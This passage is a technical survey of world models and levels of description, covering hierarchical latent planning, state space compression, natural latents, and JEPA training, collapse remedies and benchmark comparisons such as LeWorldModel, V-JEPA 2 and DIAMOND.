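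Shalizi and Moore define a description's predictive efficiency as the share of its information that helps to predict its own future. In their argon example, the energy was more efficient than the microstate, even though they predicted the energy over much longer time steps. If the time steps were swapped, the energy's efficiency would be almost 100% and the microstate's almost zero. They say a coarse description *emerges* from a finer one if it has a higher efficiency. But we can't choose a level by efficiency alone, because a light that alternates between on and off has an efficiency of 100% and doesn't help an observer who wants to know the temperature.

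### Several levels at once

LeCun proposes stacking models, with each level removing some detail from the state below it (LeCun and Manyika). The lower levels make detailed short-term predictions, and the higher ones make less detailed predictions further ahead.

Suppose a self-driving car has a journey of four and a half hours, and its most detailed model predicts a tenth of a second at a time. A rollout of the whole journey with that model takes 162,000 steps. With two more levels, the car can plan the journey in 9 half-hour steps, the next half hour in 180 ten-second steps, and the next ten seconds in 100 steps of a tenth of a second, for a total of 289. The top level needs to include the traffic on each road and the charge in the battery, but not the distance to the car in front.

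With fewer steps, errors have fewer chances to compound. But a single half-hour prediction can easily be further off than a prediction for a tenth of a second, so the stack helps only if the higher-level variables are predictable over the longer step.

Levels also shorten the search for a plan. If 4 actions are possible at each step, there are about a trillion plans of 20 steps. Suppose a higher level divides the task into four stages and considers 10 options for each, which makes 10,000 combinations. The lower level then compares only 1,024 five-step plans for each stage, so there are about 14,000 candidates in total. But the lower level will never find a good plan that bypasses the chosen stages.

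LeCun leaves one part of the problem open. "Deciding which level to use for each problem is a different story", he says.

### Experiments with robots and mazes

Researchers at Meta, New York University and two other institutions tested planning at two levels in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). The agent receives a picture of the goal and works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into latent states.
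2. A high-level planner searches for a sequence of *macro-actions* whose predicted result is close to the goal. Each macro-action is a short list of numbers that summarizes a stretch of movement.
3. The first latent state predicted along that sequence becomes a subgoal, and a low-level planner searches for movements that reach it.
4. The agent carries out the first few movements, looks again and makes a new plan.

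The researchers added the higher level to three existing world models. In one set of tasks, a real robot arm moved a cup or a box, or opened and closed drawers. In Push-T, a simulated agent pushed a T-shaped block into position. The mazes were also simulated, and their layouts were not in the training data.

| Task | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup | 0% | 70% |
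| Moving a box | 0% | 60% |
| Drawers | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5–8 squares away | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, 9–12 squares | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, 13–16 squares | 44% | 83% |

The advantage grows with the distance to the goal, which is consistent with the argument about compounding errors and search. The two-level planner also needed up to three times less computation. The researchers tested larger one-level models on Push-T to see whether extra network capacity explained the improvement, but these models did not match the two-level planner.

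The robot arm failed with one level for a different reason. To move the cup, it first has to make the scene look less like the goal picture, and the one-level planner got stuck on shortcuts that seemed to lead directly to the goal. These results come from 50 trials for each object, covering only 10 arrangements, and 35 for the drawers, covering only 7. Outcomes were very consistent for each arrangement, so the trials provide less evidence than the totals suggest. The task can also be done without a world model. π0.5-DROID, a network that turns images and a written instruction directly into movements, succeeded with the cup 68% of the time and with the box 36%, although it had far more training data.

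Both levels in this system share one latent space. The higher level takes longer steps but doesn't use a coarser state, so the experiment tests only half of LeCun's proposal.

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a design for a model that predicts latent states instead of images. In *H-JEPA* (2026), each level has its own latent space, and the higher levels use features that change more slowly. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), the levels take steps of 5, 10, 20 and 40 units of the environment's time, and each macro-action above the lowest level consists of four numbers.

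H-JEPA's developers report that it plans better than a single-level model and uses a fraction of the computation. They attribute part of this to dividing a long task into easier ones, and part to measuring progress at the same level of abstraction as the goal. For example, if the goal is a picture of a cup on a shelf, a detailed latent state may also include where the arm was in that picture. A planner using a coarser state that included only the cup would not waste effort on matching the arm's position. This is a reason for higher levels to discard detail as well as look further ahead.

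Planning at several levels can still take a lot of computation. H-JEPA's planner starts from 25 to 800 random action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. WARP-JEPA replaces these rounds with a single pass that proposes several plans, and selects the best one.

An earlier robot study, *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025), also compared versions with and without a higher level. The full system succeeded in 70.7% of trials at handling balls and a lid, compared with 51.2% for a version without the hierarchy and 37.2% for one without the abstract world model. The full system was no better than the simpler versions at opening the lid, but the percentages suggest only about 12 attempts, so one more or one fewer success would change the result by about 8 points.

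### When the coarse forecast is better

In these systems, as in a gas, a coarse prediction saves computation, though a perfect detailed model would make it unnecessary. When the detailed model is poor, the coarse prediction can also be more accurate.

Chess players have ratings based on their past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the usual formula for that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

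expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A coarse description can contain information that a more detailed model lacks. Suppose an amateur watches a chess player rated 2700 play one rated 2500. She can simulate the rest of the game by guessing one plausible move after another. But because she chooses the moves for both sides, both play at about her own strength, and each scores about 50% in her simulations. The players' ratings leave out every move, but they include the difference in strength that her simulations miss, and they give the stronger player an expected score of 76%.

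With unlimited computing power, she could make the two forecasts agree. The probability of each possible next move is the sum of the probabilities of all the games that could follow it, so a good forecast of whole games would also improve her forecast of the next move. But with about 35 legal moves at each of 80 turns, she would have to add up the probabilities of around 10¹²³ games.

The advantage of the ratings depends on the observer and the time horizon. If both players were computer programs and she had copies of them, running the copies would be better than using the ratings. Once she can see a forced checkmate in two moves, the ratings hardly matter. Before then, she could combine the two models by simulating plausible moves and giving more weight to the games that the higher-rated player wins.

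### What accuracy costs

Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, combine horizon, purpose and cost in one formula. They call the approach *state space compression*. The user first specifies which quantity ω to predict, how to measure the error d of a prediction, and a weight W(t) for each future time t. The task is then to choose a coarse-graining map φ, a coarse rule, and a read-out ρ that turns a coarse state into a prediction of ω. The best choice has the lowest value of

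K = κ × (cost of computing and measuring) + α × Σ W(t) E[d(ωₜ, ρ(zₜ))]

Here zₜ is the coarse state at time t in a rollout from z₀ = φ(x₀), and the sum is the average error over the times that matter. The constants κ and α weight computation and error, respectively.

Describing the position and velocity of every bird in a flock of 1,000 takes 6,000 numbers. Someone who wants to predict only the centre of the flock might need just 15, for its central position, total momentum and approximate shape. Whether these 15 are enough depends on how the birds react to one another.

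The formula also deals with useless descriptions. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a map from every state to pure noise passes one of the usual tests, because the full state adds nothing to a forecast of the noise. A map that collapses every state to a constant passes too. Both normally score badly on K, since neither helps to predict ω. But if ω itself is pure noise, the constant is the right choice, because it needs no computation and no other description predicts better.

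This example uses invented numbers to show how the best level changes with the price of computation. Suppose an engineer wants to predict a room's average temperature an hour from now. The last three columns give K for three prices per second of computing, with α = 1 and no measurement cost.

| Description | Error (°C) | Computing time (seconds) | K at a price of 0.00001 | K at 0.001 | K at 0.1 |
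|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.10** |
| 1,000 cells | 0.3 | 100 | 0.30 | **0.40** | 10.3 |
| 1 million cells | 0.1 | 10,000 | **0.20** | 10.1 | 1,000.1 |

The million cells are best when computing is very cheap, the thousand cells when its price is between about 0.00002 and 0.007, and the single temperature when it is expensive. The errors also depend on what the engineer wants to know. A single average temperature would do much worse at predicting how hot it will be beside the heater.

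The number of variables is only a rough guide to how much computation a model needs. A linear model with 100 variables, each depending on all 100, needs 10,000 multiplications a step, while one with 300 variables, each depending on only five, needs 1,500. Wolpert and colleagues therefore measure the computation directly.

They admit that the best description will often be very hard to find and may be impossible to compute. They suggest fixing the size of the coarse state in advance and searching only among maps of a certain form, which is roughly what researchers do when they train an encoder with a fixed number of outputs. Someone also has to decide how many seconds of computing a degree of accuracy is worth, because the formula doesn't specify this.

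### Does entropy depend on the observer?

If the best description depends on its purpose and the resources it requires, variables such as temperature and entropy seem to be partly a matter of choice. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes took this view of entropy. According to Shalizi and Moore, he held that it is purely subjective and measures how little someone knows about the molecules.

The entropy assigned to a system can depend on what the observer can distinguish. Suppose a partition between equal amounts of neon-20 and neon-22, at the same temperature and pressure, is removed. An observer who can't tell the isotopes apart will see no change and conclude that the entropy has stayed the same, while one who can will conclude that it has risen by 5.8 joules per kelvin for each mole of gas. The second observer could have used a membrane that lets only one isotope through to obtain up to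 1.7 kilojoules of work per mole from the mixing at room temperature.

Shalizi and Moore reply that on the subjective view "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it", which they call absurd. This is a good objection to the idea that ignorance causes melting, but Jaynes's view doesn't require that. Molecular motion melts the ice whether or not anyone is watching, and the entropy an observer assigns can still depend on which differences the observer tracks, as with the neon.

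They argue from their procedure for completing a description that macrostates are both subjective and objective. The dynamics determine the answer to each question, but "Nature has no preferred questions". On the choice of variables, this is closer to Jaynes's view than the joke about the ice cube suggests, since in both the observer chooses where to start.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has looked for variables that different observers would choose independently. If such variables exist, people would have a better chance of understanding the concepts inside an AI system. He calls them *natural latents*. *Natural Latents* (2025) defines them for a system with parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

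- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, the parts are independent of one another: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Any single part gives all the information about Λ that the whole system gives: I(Λ; X₁, …, Xₙ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. Every chunk has the same temperature, so any one chunk is enough to determine it. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in another.

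The chunks must contain many molecules. The energies of the molecules in a cubic millimetre of air determine the temperature to about two millionths of a degree, but an estimate from one molecule would typically be off by about 80%.

Suppose another observer uses a different variable, M, and the chunks are also independent once M is known. Any two chunks always have equal temperatures. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so knowing M must fix the temperature. M therefore contains the temperature, perhaps along with other information, and the two observers can translate that part of their descriptions. *Natural Latents* makes the stronger claim that, without further assumptions, only natural latents guarantee such a translation.

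The result depends on how we divide the system into parts. If two gases at different temperatures push against an insulating piston from opposite sides, temperature is a natural latent within each gas, but only pressure is a natural latent across the two. Some systems have no natural latent. For example, three tosses of a biased coin are independent once the bias is known, but no single toss reveals the bias. Redundancy also excludes some useful variables. The owner of a combination lock wants to know whether it is open, but no single wheel shows this.

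### One particle

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) argues against Wentworth that pressure seems natural to us because we care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared only about the position of one particle would sort the microstates by that position, and knowing the pressure would not help it locate the particle.

Wentworth answers that agents can't freely choose which macrostates to track, because their observations limit what they can distinguish. Chaos soon makes a gas particle's path unpredictable. Without extremely precise measurements, he argues, nobody can predict its position much later any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. He makes an exception for an agent that wants to know only a low-order digit of the position, since no variable would help it.

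Whether he is right about the particle depends on the time horizon. The collisions that make a molecule's path unpredictable also stop it from getting far. After one second in still air at room temperature, it is typically about 6 millimetres from its starting point along any one direction. In a box 10 centimetres wide, an agent that knew the starting position to the nearest millimetre could predict the position a second later much better than one that knew only pressure, volume and temperature. This advantage fades with a time constant of about 50 seconds, and almost none is left after five minutes. Soto's agent should therefore track the particle when forecasting a few seconds ahead, but Wentworth's answer is correct for forecasts of several minutes or more.

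Some microscopic details remain useful despite chaos. For example, an agent that can detect a mutation for antibiotic resistance has a reason to track it over any horizon.

Soto concludes that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses and possibly its goals. Wentworth accepts this but expects capable agents to converge anyway. He compares their situation to a game in which players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, a player does best to gather resources and information that would help with many possible goals. An agent in this position has reason to learn many natural latents and to pick up new ones when it needs them. Soto adds that such an agent can extend its senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras.

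The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this some support, since an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the variables those goals refer to. But even if an agent can learn each natural latent in its surroundings, limited memory prevents it from tracking them all at once. The definition of a natural latent doesn't help it choose which to track, because it doesn't include a time horizon, the resources needed to track a variable, or a purpose. Soto finds it plausible that the variables people already study will be enough to start understanding the variables an AI system uses, but he would like quantitative arguments for this. Neither he nor Wentworth measures how far different agents converge.

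## Learning the coarse state and its predictor together

When an agent's only input is camera images, nobody can list the candidate variables by hand, so researchers train an encoder and a predictor together. Chen and colleagues checked such predictions by comparing whole images. LeCun's JEPA compares latent states instead, so neither network has to generate an image.

### One training step

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, present a small JEPA with a simple design. One of its tasks is Push-T, the simulated block-pushing game. The training data are recorded images and actions, with no rewards. A training step works as follows:

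1. Take a recorded image oₜ, the five actions aₜ that followed it, and the image oₜ₊₁ that came next.
2. Encode the present image: zₜ = enc(oₜ). This turns 150,528 numbers into 192.
3. Predict the next latent state: ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ).
4. Encode the real next image with the same encoder: zₜ₊₁ = enc(oₜ₊₁).
5. Measure the squared distance between the two: L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².
6. Adjust the weights of both networks slightly to reduce L.

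This uses the commuting test again, now as a training signal. Step 3 applies the coarse rule to the coarse state, and step 4 applies the coarse-graining map after the world has changed.

Each training step uses 128 short clips, and on Push-T the predictor receives up to three successive latent states. It needs more than one because a single image can't show velocity. On a robot-arm task, Maes and colleagues used a linear read-out to estimate the arm's joint speeds from one latent state, and the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the true speeds.

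### Why collapse minimizes the loss

If the encoder returns the same vector c for every image and the predictor always returns c, then L is zero, its lowest possible value. The same trivial solution also passes the test for self-consistency.

Training can move towards this solution gradually. Halving every latent state and every prediction cuts L to a quarter without improving any forecast. This can't happen in a model that predicts images, because the real next image is fixed. In a JEPA, the encoder also produces the target, so training can lower the loss by changing the target. Collapse can also be partial, for example if all 192 numbers depend only on the block's position and not on the agent.

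### Four remedies

*Reconstructing the input* is the oldest remedy. Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the latent state. If the latent state were constant, the decoder would produce the same image every time, and the reconstruction error would be large.

The latent state must then keep whatever takes up many pixels, which isn't always what matters. Suppose a white ball covers 2 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image of a dark room. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving out the ball adds 2 to the squared error. A barely visible error of 0.03 in every background pixel adds 3.7. A network with limited capacity may therefore reproduce the background and lose the ball.

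*Predicting reward and value* ties the latent state to the task. TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang published in 2024, minimizes a weighted sum of its errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward, and the value of each action. A constant latent state can't distinguish a rewarding situation from an unrewarding one, so the encoder has to keep whatever affects reward. It can drop the rest, such as the television in the robot's room. Hansen and colleagues trained one TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters on 80 control tasks. But the remedy requires rewards, because if every recorded reward is zero, a constant latent state can reduce all three errors to zero.

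Meta's V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 use *a slowly updated target network*. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how V-JEPA works. Training hides part of a video. One encoder processes the visible part, and the predictor has to fill in the latent states of the hidden part. A second copy of the encoder sees the full video and provides the correct answer. Training adjusts only the first encoder and the predictor. The weights θ̄ of the second encoder then move slightly towards the weights θ of the first:

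θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ

If α is 0.999, the second encoder is roughly an average of the first over the last thousand steps. Training therefore can't lower the error by directly shrinking the target. But a constant latent state would still have zero loss, so it isn't obvious why this method avoids collapse. Maes and colleagues note that the theory is limited, and that such updates don't generally minimize any well-defined quantity. The slow target doesn't determine what the latent state should keep. In V-JEPA that depends mostly on the hidden blocks, since filling them in requires information about how objects continue in space and time.

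Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed *a Gaussian constraint* in LeJEPA (2025), and LeWorldModel uses it too. The latent states in a batch must be spread out like a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with the same width in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so the method projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions. Each direction gives a list of N numbers, h₁ to h_N, and the method tests how far this list is from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

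T = ∫ w(t) |(1/N) Σ exp(i t hₙ) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt

The sum describes the distribution of the list, exp(−t²/2) is what it would be for the bell curve, and w(t) is a weighting function. If every possible projection matches the bell curve, so does the full distribution. The complete loss is

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × (average of T over the directions)

with λ = 0.1. In a collapsed model each list contains one repeated number, so T is large. The constraint forces the 192 numbers to vary, but it doesn't specify what they should vary with.

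### How well LeWorldModel plans

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor. It trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, using 20,000 recorded episodes for Push-T and 10,000 for each of three other tasks.

To plan, it searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is as close as possible to the latent state of a goal picture. On Push-T, the search starts with 300 random sequences of 25 actions, and the predictor covers each sequence in five steps. The search keeps the best 30 sequences and draws 300 new ones similar to them, for up to 30 rounds, so a single plan can take 45,000 predictions.

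The success rates in the table come from *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026). PLDM is an earlier JEPA whose loss has seven terms. DINO-WM avoids collapse by training only the predictor and using DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on about 142 million images. Fast LeWorldModel is Gao and Xu's own version of LeWorldModel.

| Task | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel | Fast LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
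| Two-Room: go through a door to a target | 97% | 100% | 87% | 98% |
| Reacher: move a two-jointed arm to a position | 78% | 79% | 86% | 88% |
| Push-T | 78% | 74% | 96% | 96% |
| Cube: move a cube with a robot arm | 65% | 86% | 74% | 80% |

Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Most of the speedup comes from using one latent vector per image, where DINO-WM uses about 200. Gao and Xu measured 33.7 seconds for LeWorldModel's planning on their hardware, so the absolute times in the two papers are not comparable. Their version, which predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once instead of feeding each prediction back into the model, took 16.1 seconds.

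The success rates also vary between papers. Maes and colleagues report 92% for DINO-WM on Push-T in one of their own tables, compared with the 74% above. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) tested the released LeWorldModel and measured success rates of 86.4% on Push-T and 69.8% on Cube. It also cites an independent retraining that reached 84.5% and 64.1%.

Part of the variation is chance, since the published rates come from 50 trials per evaluation. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) estimates that a test of this size can't resolve differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points. The gap on Push-T is larger, at about ten points, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. *LeWAM* (2026) points out another problem with the Cube rates: the original test counts an episode as a success whenever the cube is within 4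 centimetres of its target, even if the gripper never reaches its goal position.

LeWorldModel does worst, relative to its rivals, on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian constraint is the cause, because it spreads the latent states over 192 dimensions when the agent's position has only two coordinates. A linear read-out still recovers that position with a correlation of 0.996, so the fault may lie in the predictor or the planner. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced the Two-Room results by training four new models for about six dollars each, although three of the four training runs at first appeared not to converge.

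These latent states are not especially compact. Push-T has five state variables: two for the agent's position, two for the block's position, and one for the block's angle. But success fell when Maes and colleagues used latent states of fewer than about 184 numbers. Chen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with small latent states.

LeWorldModel discards some visual detail. Maes and colleagues measured its prediction error when an object suddenly changed colour or jumped to a random place. The error rose significantly for jumps in all three environments, but not for changes of colour. This suits these tasks, where position matters and colour doesn't. On the Cube task, though, the model also loses most information about the angle of the cube and the gripper, which a robot may need.

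### Slow and irrelevant features

Suppose each recording has a different background that stays the same throughout. An encoder could represent only the background and ignore everything that moves. The next latent state would then be easy to predict because it would equal the present one. The latent states would also vary between recordings, so they could satisfy the Gaussian constraint. Both terms of LeWorldModel's loss could therefore be near zero, although the latent states would contain no information about the agent. The constraint doesn't prevent this because LeWorldModel applies it across recordings at each time step, and nothing requires the latent state to change within a recording.

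*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) demonstrated the problem with videos of a moving dot. The researchers trained several models and tested how well the dot's position could be read from each model's latent state. The JEPA models worked well when the background noise changed in every frame, because they could not predict the noise and ignored it, but they failed when the noise stayed fixed. A model trained to reconstruct the image handled fixed noise unless the noise was strong, since the model had to reproduce the dot as well as the background.

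The proof behind this result showed that a background-only encoder can reach zero loss, but not that training would favor it. *H-JEPA* gives a stronger proof and calls the failure *slow-feature collapse*. It adds that objects with predictable motion, such as a clock or fan, cause the same problem as a fixed background.

One remedy is an *inverse-dynamics* term. A third network must predict the agent's action from the latent states immediately before and after it, which is impossible if those states contain only the background. *CF-JEPA* (2026) tested LeWorldModel and two models with this term, SMWM and CF-JEPA, on images with added visual distractors.

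| Task | LeWorldModel | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 33% | 98% | 95% |
| Reacher | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Cube | 42% | 84% | 85% |

With distractors, LeWorldModel went from being the best of these models on Push-T to failing almost every time, so its high score on clean images is weak evidence of how it would do in an ordinary room. CF-JEPA addresses this problem, but without distractors its success rate was 25 percentage points below LeWorldModel's on Reacher and 18 points below on Push-T.

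An inverse-dynamics term also favours things the agent controls. A driver's actions have no effect on a traffic light, for example, so this term alone doesn't train the encoder to keep the light's colour. In the 2022 experiments, the term worked very well with one dot, but with three it failed to capture the other two.

Another remedy applies to *contrastive* models, which learn to pick the true next latent state from a set of decoys. If the decoys come from other recordings, the model can identify the true state from the background alone. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) takes the decoys from other moments of the same recording, where the background is the same, so the model has to use something that changes during the recording.

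### Events that are relevant but uncertain

LeWorldModel's predictor, like those of many other JEPA models, returns a single latent state. The best single prediction under squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Because a JEPA trains its encoder along with its predictor, it can also lower its error by leaving unpredictable details out of the latent state.

Suppose one of the 192 numbers has a variance of 1. If it records a detail that is as random as a coin toss in each frame, such as whether a certain leaf points left or right, even the best prediction has an expected squared error of 1. If it records something perfectly predictable, the error can be 0. Training therefore favours predictable content whether or not it matters, so only one of LeCun's two reasons for dropping a detail still applies, which is that the detail is unpredictable. This works well for the leaf, which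 doesn't matter, but not for an approaching car, which matters even though it may unpredictably turn off before the junction.

The effects of a car's turn last, unlike those of the leaves. If the number is 0 before the turn and then stays at −1 or +1, the model makes a large error only once. Over a hundred steps, the average error is 0.01, low enough that the encoder may keep the number. But before the turn, the model will still predict 0, a state in which the car has gone neither way.

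This matters to the driver waiting to turn across the traffic. If pulling out is equally likely to gain 1 point or lose 100, it is worth −49.5 points on average. A planner can't calculate this average from a single predicted state halfway between the two outcomes unless the score changes linearly between them. Depending on how the latent space is arranged, the halfway state might even look safe.

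LeCun's 2022 position paper solves this by giving the predictor an extra input:

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ, u)

Here u is a *latent variable* that stands for whatever the present state doesn't determine. In the example, one bit is enough, since one value of u means the car turns and the other means it goes straight. During training, the model finds the value of u that best fits what happened. When planning, it tries different values and gets a definite future for each. The amount of information in u has to be limited, because if u could take a different value for every possible image, it could specify the next state by itself, and the predictor would learn nothing from the present state.

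This lists the possible futures but doesn't say how likely they are. Dreamer instead learns a distribution over latent states and draws samples from it. Before the next image arrives, the predictor gives each possible latent state a probability p(z). Once the image is available, the encoder gives a more definite distribution q(z). The loss includes the mismatch between them:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log₂ [q(z)/p(z)]

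Suppose the image shows clearly which way the car went, and both ways are equally common. A predictor that gives each way a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit every time. A predictor that gives one way 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits when the car goes that way and 3.3 bits when it doesn't, or about 1.7 bits on average. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. Sampling from p then produces imagined futures in which the car turns off half the time and goes straight on the other half.

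Dreamer's encoder could still avoid the 1-bit penalty by not recording the turn. Whether it does depends on how much knowing the turn helps the model reconstruct images and predict rewards. The encoder will usually record a turn that affects many pixels or a large reward, but it may omit the exact shape of a leaf.

Kim lists representing uncertain futures as a separate criterion for judging world models, so a model can predict well on average and still fail it. LeWorldModel's scores are not evidence of whether it meets this criterion. Two-Room, for example, has deterministic dynamics, so averaging over possible futures would not lower the model's score there.

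### The case for predicting latent states

The dispute over predicting pixels is partly about where to measure the error. Like a JEPA, Dreamer and most modern video generators compress images before predicting, but they train the compressed version to reproduce the image, which a JEPA doesn't have to do. In their robotics tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give the usual argument for abstraction, that a model that predicts images may have to account for lighting, texture and background that don't matter to the task.

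Garrido and colleagues tested this idea using *violation of expectation*, a method from infant psychology. They showed a model pairs of nearly identical videos, one of which contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolled behind a screen and vanished. They measured the model's prediction error on each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the larger error. Guessing would give 50%.

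V-JEPA, trained only on ordinary videos, was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than networks with random weights, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video. A smaller V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored above 70% on each property tested in that experiment.

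However, this isn't a controlled comparison of pixels and latent states, because V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also differed in their training videos and masking. For each model, the researchers chose how much of each video to show based on which setting scored best. They say the results do not rule out physical understanding in pixel models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

V-JEPA did well on tests where objects vanish or change shape, but it did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such events may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may need to act on objects to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, makes a similar suggestion in its title. On IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta released in 2025, most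 models scored close to chance, while people were almost always right.

V-JEPA 2 provided more practical evidence the same year. Meta's researchers trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor that takes actions as input on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They compared it with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator they had adapted to the same kind of robot data. They used both models to plan a real robot arm's movements towards a goal shown in a picture, with ten trials per task.

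| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates. This is good evidence that latent prediction is more practical for this style of planning. It doesn't show that Cosmos's predictions were less accurate, because a faster video model could have searched more thoroughly. The researchers also supplied intermediate goal pictures for the pick-and-place tasks. The one-level planner that failed to move a cup in the later experiments didn't have these pictures.

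### The case for keeping the detail

In some tasks a few pixels decide the outcome. DIAMOND, which Eloi Alonso and colleagues published in 2024, is a diffusion model that predicts the next frame of an Atari game directly. An agent learns to play entirely inside the model's predictions. On a benchmark of 26 games, with about two hours of real play each, the agent's average score was 1.46 times a human player's. This was the highest score for any agent trained entirely inside a world model, compared with about 1.10 times the human level for DreamerV3.

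Alonso and colleagues attribute the improvement to visual detail, and point to games such as *Breakout*, where the agent has to see a tiny ball. But very high scores in a few games raise DIAMOND's average. With the top and bottom quarters of the results excluded, DIAMOND scored 0.641 and STORM, an earlier model that predicts compressed latent states, scored 0.636. EfficientZero, MuZero's successor, had already averaged 1.94 times the human level without predicting images, though it also searches ahead while playing. DIAMOND therefore shows that pixel prediction can work well in Atari games, but not that it is necessary.

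DIAMOND also shows a good way to handle uncertainty. In *Boxing*, the model is given the player's actions but not the opponent's. When it generated each frame in a single step, the opponent appeared as a blur between several possible positions. Refining the frame over several steps instead produced a sharp picture of the opponent in one of those positions.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, applies reconstruction on a larger scale. Its encoder learns to reproduce video frames, and a second network learns to generate future latent states. Nobody has to specify which details of *Minecraft* matter for such a model. The agent learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and practised only inside its own world model. Obtaining diamonds in *Minecraft* takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the real game, though it succeeded in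 only 0.7% of attempts. Its training doesn't separate the effect of reconstruction from that of the other components.

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument for detail in *Critiques of World Models*. They say a world model should simulate "all actionable possibilities of the real world", and define it as a distribution over next states rather than a single prediction. Their proposed architecture, PAN, predicts latent states at several levels but is trained with a "generative loss grounded in observation data", so its predictions must eventually produce something that researchers can compare with a real observation.

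The failures described above support this objection. An encoder that records nothing and an encoder that records only the background both produce outputs that are easy to predict. The Gaussian constraint rules out the first but not the second. A reconstruction loss would penalize both if the missing object took up enough of the image.

*LeWorldModel*, which LeCun co-wrote and which appeared eight months later, reports a result that serves as a partial reply. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that the model then used capacity on visual details that don't matter for control. Only the loss changed, so this comparison is more direct than any of those between different systems. But it covers one task with a plain background, and the success rate with reconstruction varied by about 7.5 points between training runs. In the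 moving-dot experiment, by contrast, reconstruction helped when the background noise was fixed.

The inverse-dynamics term may offer a compromise. Recorded actions are real-world data, just as images are, so requiring them to be predictable from the latent state also prevents the encoder from learning an arbitrary target, without requiring the model to reconstruct images. Kim thinks reconstruction can help when a task depends on geometry, but hurts when it uses up limited capacity on details irrelevant to action.

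By late 2026, the two approaches were used partly for different purposes. Many robot controllers take camera images as input, so testing or training one inside a world model requires a model that produces images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates scenes that a person or an agent can explore at 24 frames a second, and that stay consistent for a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways that robots use video models. Some robots generate a video of the task being completed and then work out the movements that would produce it, but errors in the video can lead to the wrong movements. Others use the internal features of a video model without generating the full video, which takes much less computation. In those systems, a network trained to predict images supplies a latent state.

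## Whether trained world models are self-consistent

Success rates measure a whole agent, including its planner, so they can't show whether a model's latent states predict its later latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this separately from task success in three models. DreamerV3 reconstructs its input, TD-MPC2 predicts reward and value instead, and LeWorldModel learns without rewards or reconstruction.

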